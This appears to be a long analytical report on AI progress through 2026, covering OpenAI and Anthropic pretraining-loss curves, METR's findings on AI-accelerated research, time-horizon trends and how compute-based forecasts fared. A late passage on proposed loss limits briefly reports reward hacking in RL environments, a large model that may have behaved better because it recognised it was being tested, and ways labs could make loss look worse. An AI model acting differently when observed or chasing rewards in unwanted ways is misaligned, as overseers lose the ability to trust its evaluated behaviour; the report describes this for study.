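In METR's analysis of the OpenAI data, Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 models, plotted by release date. The best fit puts the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The unreleased model, which METR left out of the fit, has a loss 0.029 below Astra's, or about two months of progress at the new rate.

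The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a range of about four to 10, depending on how METR fits the trend. The fit estimates the starting level, the date of the break and both slopes from only 13 points. If o1 and o3 used GPT-4o's base, as SemiAnalysis reports, those points are also not independent, because the flat stretch includes one pretraining run counted several times.

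The measured speedup depends even more on the choice of baseline. Loss fell by around 0.08 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the 2026 rate is only about twice that. From GPT-4 to o3, loss fell by around 0.004 a year, and the 2026 rate is dozens of times faster. METR's figure averages these two periods. It is good evidence that something changed in early 2026, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI's pretraining research became seven times as productive.

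Anthropic's curve bends less. On average, its loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November 2026. The first average includes the drop to Mythos Preview, so it may hide an earlier speed-up. The second depends on unreleased models, which appear on the curve earlier than they would if plotted by release date. Between two released models, Mythos Preview and Opus 5.5, loss fell by only 0.017 a year. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

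### Delayed research and larger runs

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had a pretraining problem and fixed it. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that METR should have treated this as the default hypothesis. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud's timing coincides almost exactly with the break. Five or six months passed between Spud and the model that gw believes solved the Navier–Stokes problem, while outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its pretraining, apply the accumulated research and then start one or more larger runs.

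Anthropic is a rough comparison, since its loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If delayed research caused the break in OpenAI's curve, Anthropic should have had less to catch up on and its curve should bend less, which it does. METR also thinks OpenAI's flat start may explain part of the difference between the two companies.

Larger runs alone could hardly have produced this fall in loss. A speaker in *GPT 4.5* explains that each whole number in the GPT series meant a 100-fold increase, presumably in compute, so half a step would be about tenfold. The half step to GPT-4.5 reduced loss by 0.034, from 0.91 to 0.876. Astra's loss is another 0.115 lower. At the same rate, that would require more than three further tenfold increases, or over 2,000 times GPT-4.5's compute. No lab had close to that much compute, and returns to scale usually diminish, which would raise the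 requirement further.

Much of the improvement must therefore have come from better methods or data. Kaplan similarly says that algorithmic progress lowered loss at Anthropic, even though most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Raschka would like OpenAI to plot its losses against training FLOP instead of dates, which would show directly how much of the improvement came from scale.

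SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute between early 2024 and late 2026. If their total compute grew three- to fourfold a year, pretraining compute still rose over that period, but only by a factor of about two to five. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell fastest when pretraining's share of compute was near its lowest.

### Help from AI

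The labs' growing use of research agents could also have improved pretraining. Anthropic has published the most evidence of this kind. *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

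METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic, to avoid accelerating other developers, redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

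AI help is unlikely to have started the faster fall in loss at OpenAI. The change began in February 2026, but agents worked fewer total hours than the company's researchers until June. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had grown by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If AI help had doubled the speed of research at Anthropic, Grendel1209 would expect a large effect at OpenAI too, unless the two companies were pursuing very different strategies. Still, one good idea can matter more than many experiments, and agents could have contributed to the later models, including Astra.

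### Could the break be a measurement error?

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, and adds that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one has a larger vocabulary, so it usually needs fewer tokens for the same text, and each token carries more information. If a file takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token adds up to 910. A model that predicted the file equally well with the new tokenizer would have a loss of 0.958 per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be an improvement of almost 6%, even though the two models' losses per token are nearly the same.

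If OpenAI did not correct for the tokenizer change, its curve is too flat between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and understates the progress. The error would not affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, and it would not make loss drop in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again.

OpenAI tests every model on the same small sample of code, so if the sample happens to be easy, it is easy for all of them, and chance would not make loss fall steadily from one model to the next. Repeated use of the sample is a greater concern. If researchers choose training methods because they lower loss on the company's code, loss on that code may fall faster than loss on other text.

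Newer models also train on more code, which could make a test on code misleading. Ivanov calculated losses on web text, code and a mixture of other data, all written after the models' training cutoffs. Results on the three sets were strongly correlated, and the choice of set barely changed the findings. This makes it less likely that the extra code training alone explains the break, though Ivanov tested open-weight models and not OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss also fell faster on separate data, but this is weaker support because the change is less clear. The break is probably real, but its exact size could depend partly on the test.

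### Why capability scores show no matching break

A sudden improvement in pretraining should also raise capability scores. But neither ECI nor METR's own index, MCI, shows a break to match the one in OpenAI's loss, according to a December 5 METR research note by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. A possible explanation from the note, as summarised by Techkoll, is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens as well as in the quality of their base. Models can use many tokens on both indices, so using them better can raise a model's score even when loss hardly changes.

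METR hypothesizes in a note that OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025 improved mainly by making better use of long reasoning, and that its 2026 models improved more through better base models. One source of gains would then have replaced another, keeping overall progress at a similar pace. METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis also requires a coincidence, because gains from longer reasoning must have slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up, and by about enough to offset them. METR could test it by comparing old and new models at the same fixed token budgets.

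The indices may also be poor at detecting a break. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A test on which the best models already score near the maximum cannot show a large improvement. The size of an ECI point also depends on the statistical model behind the index, so 10 points near 170 need not be the same improvement as 10 points near 130, and a straight line on this scale could be a curve on another.

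The comparison can establish little when loss changes, because the exchange rates calculated earlier give very different estimates of pretraining's contribution. Loss fell by about 0.14 from GPT-5.2 to Astra, which should have raised the score by about 13 points at the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 rate and about 44 at the GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 rate. Astra's AECI was 24 points above GPT-5.2's ECI, so pretraining could explain about half of the gain or more than all of it. The 24 points also came in 11 months, compared with 19 months for the previous 24, so OpenAI's progress may have sped up in 2026 after all. But Astra's gain is measured across two versions of the index, which agree to within about two points on the older models in the table and may differ more on newer ones.

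### Two labs, two speed-ups

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score across all developers rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The break in ECI comes five months before OpenAI announced o1, but its date is imprecise because there are so few frontier models.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread with an entry on this from late 2026, separated the trend by company. The acceleration of 2024 turned out to be OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such change that year, but their trend steepened by a similar factor in late 2025.

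| Lab | Capability trend steepened | Pretraining loss began to fall faster |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | mid-to-late 2024, about twofold | February 2026, four- to tenfold |
| Anthropic | late 2025, about twofold | 2026, less clearly |

Each lab sped up only once, whereas separate speed-ups from reasoning and AI help should have left the frontier moving four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that large-scale RL, which Anthropic began using later than OpenAI, caused the speed-up METR found at Anthropic.

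The Sonnet models fit this only partly. From Claude 3.6 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's capability score rose 7.6 points in four months at the same loss, so post-training was already producing large gains by February 2025. RL might still have reached a much larger scale later that year. Loss also fell during 2026, and RL cannot explain that. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone. A one-time jump could come from a larger base model, in which case AI help would explain less of the gain.

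OpenAI's trend is easier to interpret than Anthropic's. OpenAI's capability scores began rising faster while its pretraining loss stayed flat, so larger or better pretraining did not cause the acceleration. At Anthropic, better pretraining, more RL and help from AI overlapped, and the published figures do not separate their effects.

### A stalled curve is not a limit

RL, together with the long reasoning it made useful, explains most of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025. The loss data show that pretraining could still improve models substantially, although many observers at the time concluded otherwise.

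GPT-4.5 was already evidence in February 2025 that pretraining still worked, because its larger pretraining run lowered loss and raised the capability score by almost nine points over GPT-4o. OpenAI kept using the older base because RL gave a bigger improvement at lower cost. Loss stayed flat across OpenAI's releases because few of them had new pretraining. It would also have stayed flat if pretraining had stopped working, so the flat curve alone isn't evidence that it had.

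OpenAI's spending moved towards RL in 2025, and RL was producing gains that year, but a forecaster would have been wrong to assume that this would continue. Pretraining improved quickly in 2026, after its share of compute had been falling for a long time. In the chess experiments described earlier, models with more pretraining also gained more from each increase in RL. If language models behave the same way, some of the benefit of OpenAI's lower pretraining losses will appear only after further RL.

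### Loss as a limit on AI development

Both companies published these figures as part of an argument over how to slow down frontier AI. Pachocki proposes that each lab commit not to go below certain losses until it can better understand and monitor its models. Loss covers many abilities in a single number, does not reach a maximum as benchmarks do, and is available before RL begins. It may also warn of abilities that nobody has tested for. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of around 0.68 to 0.70. If loss kept falling at METR's 2026 rate, OpenAI would have a successor to its internal model in that range in less than three months.

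Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure the gains from RL, so a limit could block GPT-4.5 and allow the more capable o3. Labs could also manipulate it easily. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists three ways to make loss look worse without weakening the finished model: changing the end of the training schedule, adding training objectives and using mismatched text formats. A lab would give up almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for low loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but could be arbitrarily capable.

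Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to apply more RL to smaller models, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together, the smallest scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest 2.67, a result Kaplan calls preliminary. The largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being observed.

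Kaplan acknowledges the risk that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores (such as ECI), tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's earlier proposal to track compute allocation also covered AI-led research and the oversight of agents.

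Each company stands to gain from its own position. Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI, but they also publicize the area where the company had improved most. The argument that larger base models behave better gives Anthropic a reason to keep building them. Its figures also show an unreleased model well ahead of anything on sale, which helps a company that filed to sell shares in October. AECI favors Claude somewhat, because Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

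Self-interest is only part of the explanation, though. A common limit on capability scores would probably restrict Anthropic first, since its internal model scores 10 points above Astra, and OpenAI proposed a limit on the kind of training in which it was gaining fastest. Both companies have agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to employees'. Those evaluators could measure GPT and Claude models on the same private text, correcting for the tokenizer, to find out how much of the difference between the two curves comes from the tests.

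## Forecasts based on the division of compute, and how they turned out

Since early 2025, several forecasters have used estimates of how labs divide their compute to predict how AI would develop. They typically picked an input that labs were scaling quickly, worked out how long it could keep growing at that rate, and predicted what would happen afterwards. Enough time has passed to check some of these predictions.

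### RL catching up with pretraining

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted that RL compute would reach the scale of total training compute within about a year. The prediction was based on little data. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart, but had not published the amount for either model. Epoch AI therefore used DeepSeek's R1 in place of o1, because their benchmark scores were close. It estimated that R1's RL took 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining the base model.

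Some reasoning models had used much less compute for RL. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, RL used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining the original base model, and for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning it used less than 0.01% as much. But both had first been trained on examples written by other reasoning models, so they were a poor guide to how much RL compute went into models that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI also cited a January 2025 essay by Amodei, who wrote that every company was still spending little on RL and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains".

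The largest training runs at the time took more than 10^26 FLOP, or about 170 times the compute used for R1's RL. At a tenfold increase every three to five months, RL compute would reach that scale in 7 to 11 months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI thought that progress in reasoning models might slow down too.

xAI released Grok 4 two months after the forecast. If the launch slide was accurate and RL used chips less efficiently than pretraining did, Grok 4's RL took between 6 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP by the estimates given earlier. That is 100 to 270 times R1's, only six months after R1's release. RL therefore seems to have caught up at xAI at least as quickly as Epoch AI expected, when measured in GPU-time.

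It is harder to tell whether the same happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. McCandlish's limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of the 2026 Claude models covers pretraining and RL together, and SemiAnalysis's estimate that post-training takes 55% of the two companies' compute includes experiments. RL probably reached the scale of pretraining at both companies, but no published number confirms this for a particular model.

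Epoch AI had said that progress might slow, but it did not. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in late 2026 as before. Epoch AI had also pointed out that better data and algorithms, more than compute, might have produced most of the gains in reasoning models, in which case progress might not slow. Its estimate of how compute was divided was good enough to predict the growth of RL compute but not the pace of progress.

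### The trend in time horizons

Forecasters usually look for a slowdown in METR's 50% time horizons. METR estimates each horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results on more than a hundred software tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
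| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

Horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days. According to ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the doubling time fell to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

Forecasting from trend lines alone underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already seemed much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was more than twice as long.

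The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure such a model well. After METR expanded it in January 2026, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

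The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

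A more serious problem affects the acceleration of 2024. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs only a small improvement to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but a much larger one to move from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were both in the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the rapid growth that followed GPT-4o may come from the time-horizon scale. This does not explain the growth from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, because both had horizons well above 30 minutes.

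### Nesov's one-time gain

After GPT-5's release in 2025, Vladimir Nesov proposed that horizons were growing faster because the scale of RL was catching up with that of pretraining. Nesov thought it had almost caught up for Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5. If the extra growth stopped soon, horizons would return to their old growth rate, less than a year ahead of the old trend. Toby Ord used similar reasoning when he expected one or two more jumps before RL scaling stopped being cheap.

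Nesov's figure fitted the data available at the time. With doubling times of 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, models were about 0.8 doublings ahead of the old trend by August 2025, or about six months at the old rate of one doubling every 210 days.

The horizon then grew from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 12 hours in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. At the old rate, this growth would have taken over 16 months, so the lead over the old trend grew by another 10 months, to about 16 months. The calculation is rough, partly because METR enlarged its task suite between the two measurements. If the horizon for Opus 4.6 were 5.3 hours, the lowest plausible value, the lead would be only eight months, still within Nesov's limit.

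Later evidence makes it likely that the lead grew to more than a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If horizons kept growing at that rate until November, even a lead of eight months in February would have grown to at least 13. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR published an updated analysis with longer tasks in November, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

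This is all consistent with Nesov's account of RL, whose extra growth may have ended much as Nesov expected while other inputs took over. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in February 2026, and METR thinks AI has sped up research at Anthropic. The compute split that Nesov used shows neither change. The mistake was to treat the end of RL's catch-up as the end of fast progress. Other forecasters also made it in early 2026, when they predicted a slowdown that year and a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027.

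The same facts supported an equally plausible argument for the opposite forecast, that 2025 might bring a very large jump if scaling RL took little compute and worked well. ryan_greenblatt had taken this possibility seriously, describing such a jump as a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was just over a quarter of that. Large increases in RL had brought faster progress that year but no sudden leap. RL's low starting point showed that labs could multiply its compute quickly, but not how much each increase would improve capability.

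### GPT-5, GPT-4.5 and the prediction for GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI explained why GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and predicted that GPT-6 probably would not. It estimated that the new reasoning methods could give a model the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But RL experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, and OpenAI may not have had enough suitable training problems. It was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he thinks OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

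The prediction for GPT-6 was based on the growth of post-training compute, which an estimate cited by Epoch AI put at tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from using a hundredth as much compute as pretraining to using the same amount in eight months. Tripling post-training would then take nearly as much compute as tripling both, so scaling it alone would no longer save OpenAI much compute compared with a larger training run. Epoch AI expected the company to have many more chips by then, but warned that a shortage of good pretraining data or RL environments might still limit training.

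OpenAI has since released several GPT-6 models, but the prediction cannot be scored. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which lists its publications from November and early December 2026, contains no estimate of the models' training compute.

The indirect evidence is mixed. OpenAI probably had enough capacity. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that the largest site could complete that many runs in a month. Twenty runs at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP each would total about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 took perhaps 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, if the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips and training days are right and the H100s ran at 40% utilisation. Such a site could have repeated that run in about three weeks.

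Anthropic's experience shows that a lab could also have made great progress without a run of that size. Most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, yet many were far more capable than GPT-4.5. GPT-6.2 Astra had a much lower pretraining loss, but better methods or data must account for much of the improvement, so it doesn't show that a run of that size was necessary.

Epoch AI correctly predicted that OpenAI would return to improving pretraining, but assumed that the company would do so mainly by using more compute. The division of compute cannot show how much methods can still improve.

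### The allocations in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues made a more ambitious forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, although their median dates were somewhat later.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumed that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and that the leading company's share of it would grow 1.5-fold a year, so the company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year until the end of 2027. The company would shift compute away from pretraining and serving towards post-training, synthetic data and research automation. Running the AI systems that did research would take only 5–10% of its compute. The forecast was that AI labour would eventually drive progress by finding better algorithms faster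 than people could.

The assumption about total compute has held up well. OpenAI's compute grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year.

The predicted direction of the shift also looks right. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, pretraining's share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic has fallen steeply since early 2024. Serving took a smaller share of Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 than in 2025. AI agents doing research were still using well under 5% of OpenAI's compute in August 2026, if OpenAI's figures for agent use are a good guide. At that month's rate, a year of agents for 1,000 researchers would cost about 0.5% of $50 billion, though three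 or four more monthly doublings would bring it to 5%.

The forecast was least accurate on the size of training runs. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains a model called Agent-1 with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, compared with AI 2027's figure of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) was that no company had yet done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though they were extremely uncertain. By the estimate above, Agent-1 would have needed about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4.5.

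AI 2027's *Research* page also predicts models trained on 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2027, or about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model is less than a tenth of that. Lee expects a Microsoft site to be able to complete more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Even at that site, a run of the size AI 2027 predicts would take over four months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded other predictions and found that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion. AI 2027 had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, but the best model reached 74.5%.

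At 65% of the predicted pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo pushed these dates back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly in future.

They soon began revising their forecasts in the other direction. The April update moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate that date, one based on how much AI speeds up a lab's software engineers and the other on how fast revenue grows. Nobody knew how long a time horizon AI would need to automate a lab's coding, or whether any time horizon would be enough. These measures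 all concern what AI can do or is worth, rather than how labs divide their compute.

The largest revision followed METR's November report on Anthropic. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration it found there came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, the probability of such a speed-up had been below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. They now expect an AI that can replace a lab's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

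Their scenario therefore overestimated the largest training runs but, if METR is right, expected AI to speed up research slightly later than it did. The two errors suggest that such a speed-up needed much less training compute than the scenario assumed. Agent-1 was trained with at least 40 times as much compute as most Claude models of 2026, the year in which METR found the speed-up at Anthropic.

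How accurate the scenario looks also depends on which tasks are measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with data on tasks that employees at OpenAI and Google give to AI. At a success rate of 80%, the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as those in the OpenAI data and 114 times as long as those in the Google data. An extrapolation from METR's data gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, while Naam's figures imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work.

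Much of this difference probably comes from the tasks. METR's are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while work inside a company often depends on context and judgement. Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do most 12-hour jobs in a lab, though it does not show that progress on METR's tasks was slower than reported. METR described a similar weakness in its November update. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. RL is hard to apply to such work because no program can check the result, so even a large increase in RL compute may improve models' performance on it slowly.

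### Where the errors came from

| Forecast | Split behind it | Outcome by December 2026 | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025: RL catches up within about a year, and progress may then slow | RL well below pretraining but growing tenfold every few months | RL probably caught up, at least at xAI; progress did not slow | assuming that slower growth in RL would mean slower progress |
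| Nesov, 2025: a one-time gain of less than a year | RL close to pretraining for Grok 4 and possibly GPT-5 | lead over the old trend probably more than a year | improvements that the split could not show |
| Epoch AI, September 2025: GPT-6 probably uses more training compute than GPT-4.5 | pretraining about 100 times post-training, with the ratio shrinking fast | unknown | cannot be judged |
| AI 2027, April 2025: labs shift compute to post-training and automated research, which speeds up progress | less for pretraining and serving | growth and direction of compute held; training runs much smaller; speed-up from AI slightly early | assuming that the speed-up required very large training runs |

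A badly wrong estimate of the split is not the clearest explanation for any of the failures, partly because the estimates are so hard to check. For instance, if GPT-5's RL took far less compute than its pretraining, RL still had room to grow quickly in 2026, and Nesov's argument went wrong earlier than the table suggests.

Forecasters also disagree about what kept progress fast. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through RL, and not from more research effort. METR guesses that AI labour accounts for 80% of the acceleration, which would leave 20% for RL and everything else. But METR compared Anthropic's current pace with a period that already included the first reasoning models, so the baseline includes any speed-up that RL had brought by then.

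Anthropic has the data to test several of these forecasts. According to METR's summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR figures on pretraining and RL, including the training compute used for each. These figures could show whether the growth of Anthropic's RL compute slowed once it had caught up, and whether progress continued anyway. But the public version of METR's report, which includes Anthropic's redactions, does not settle either question.
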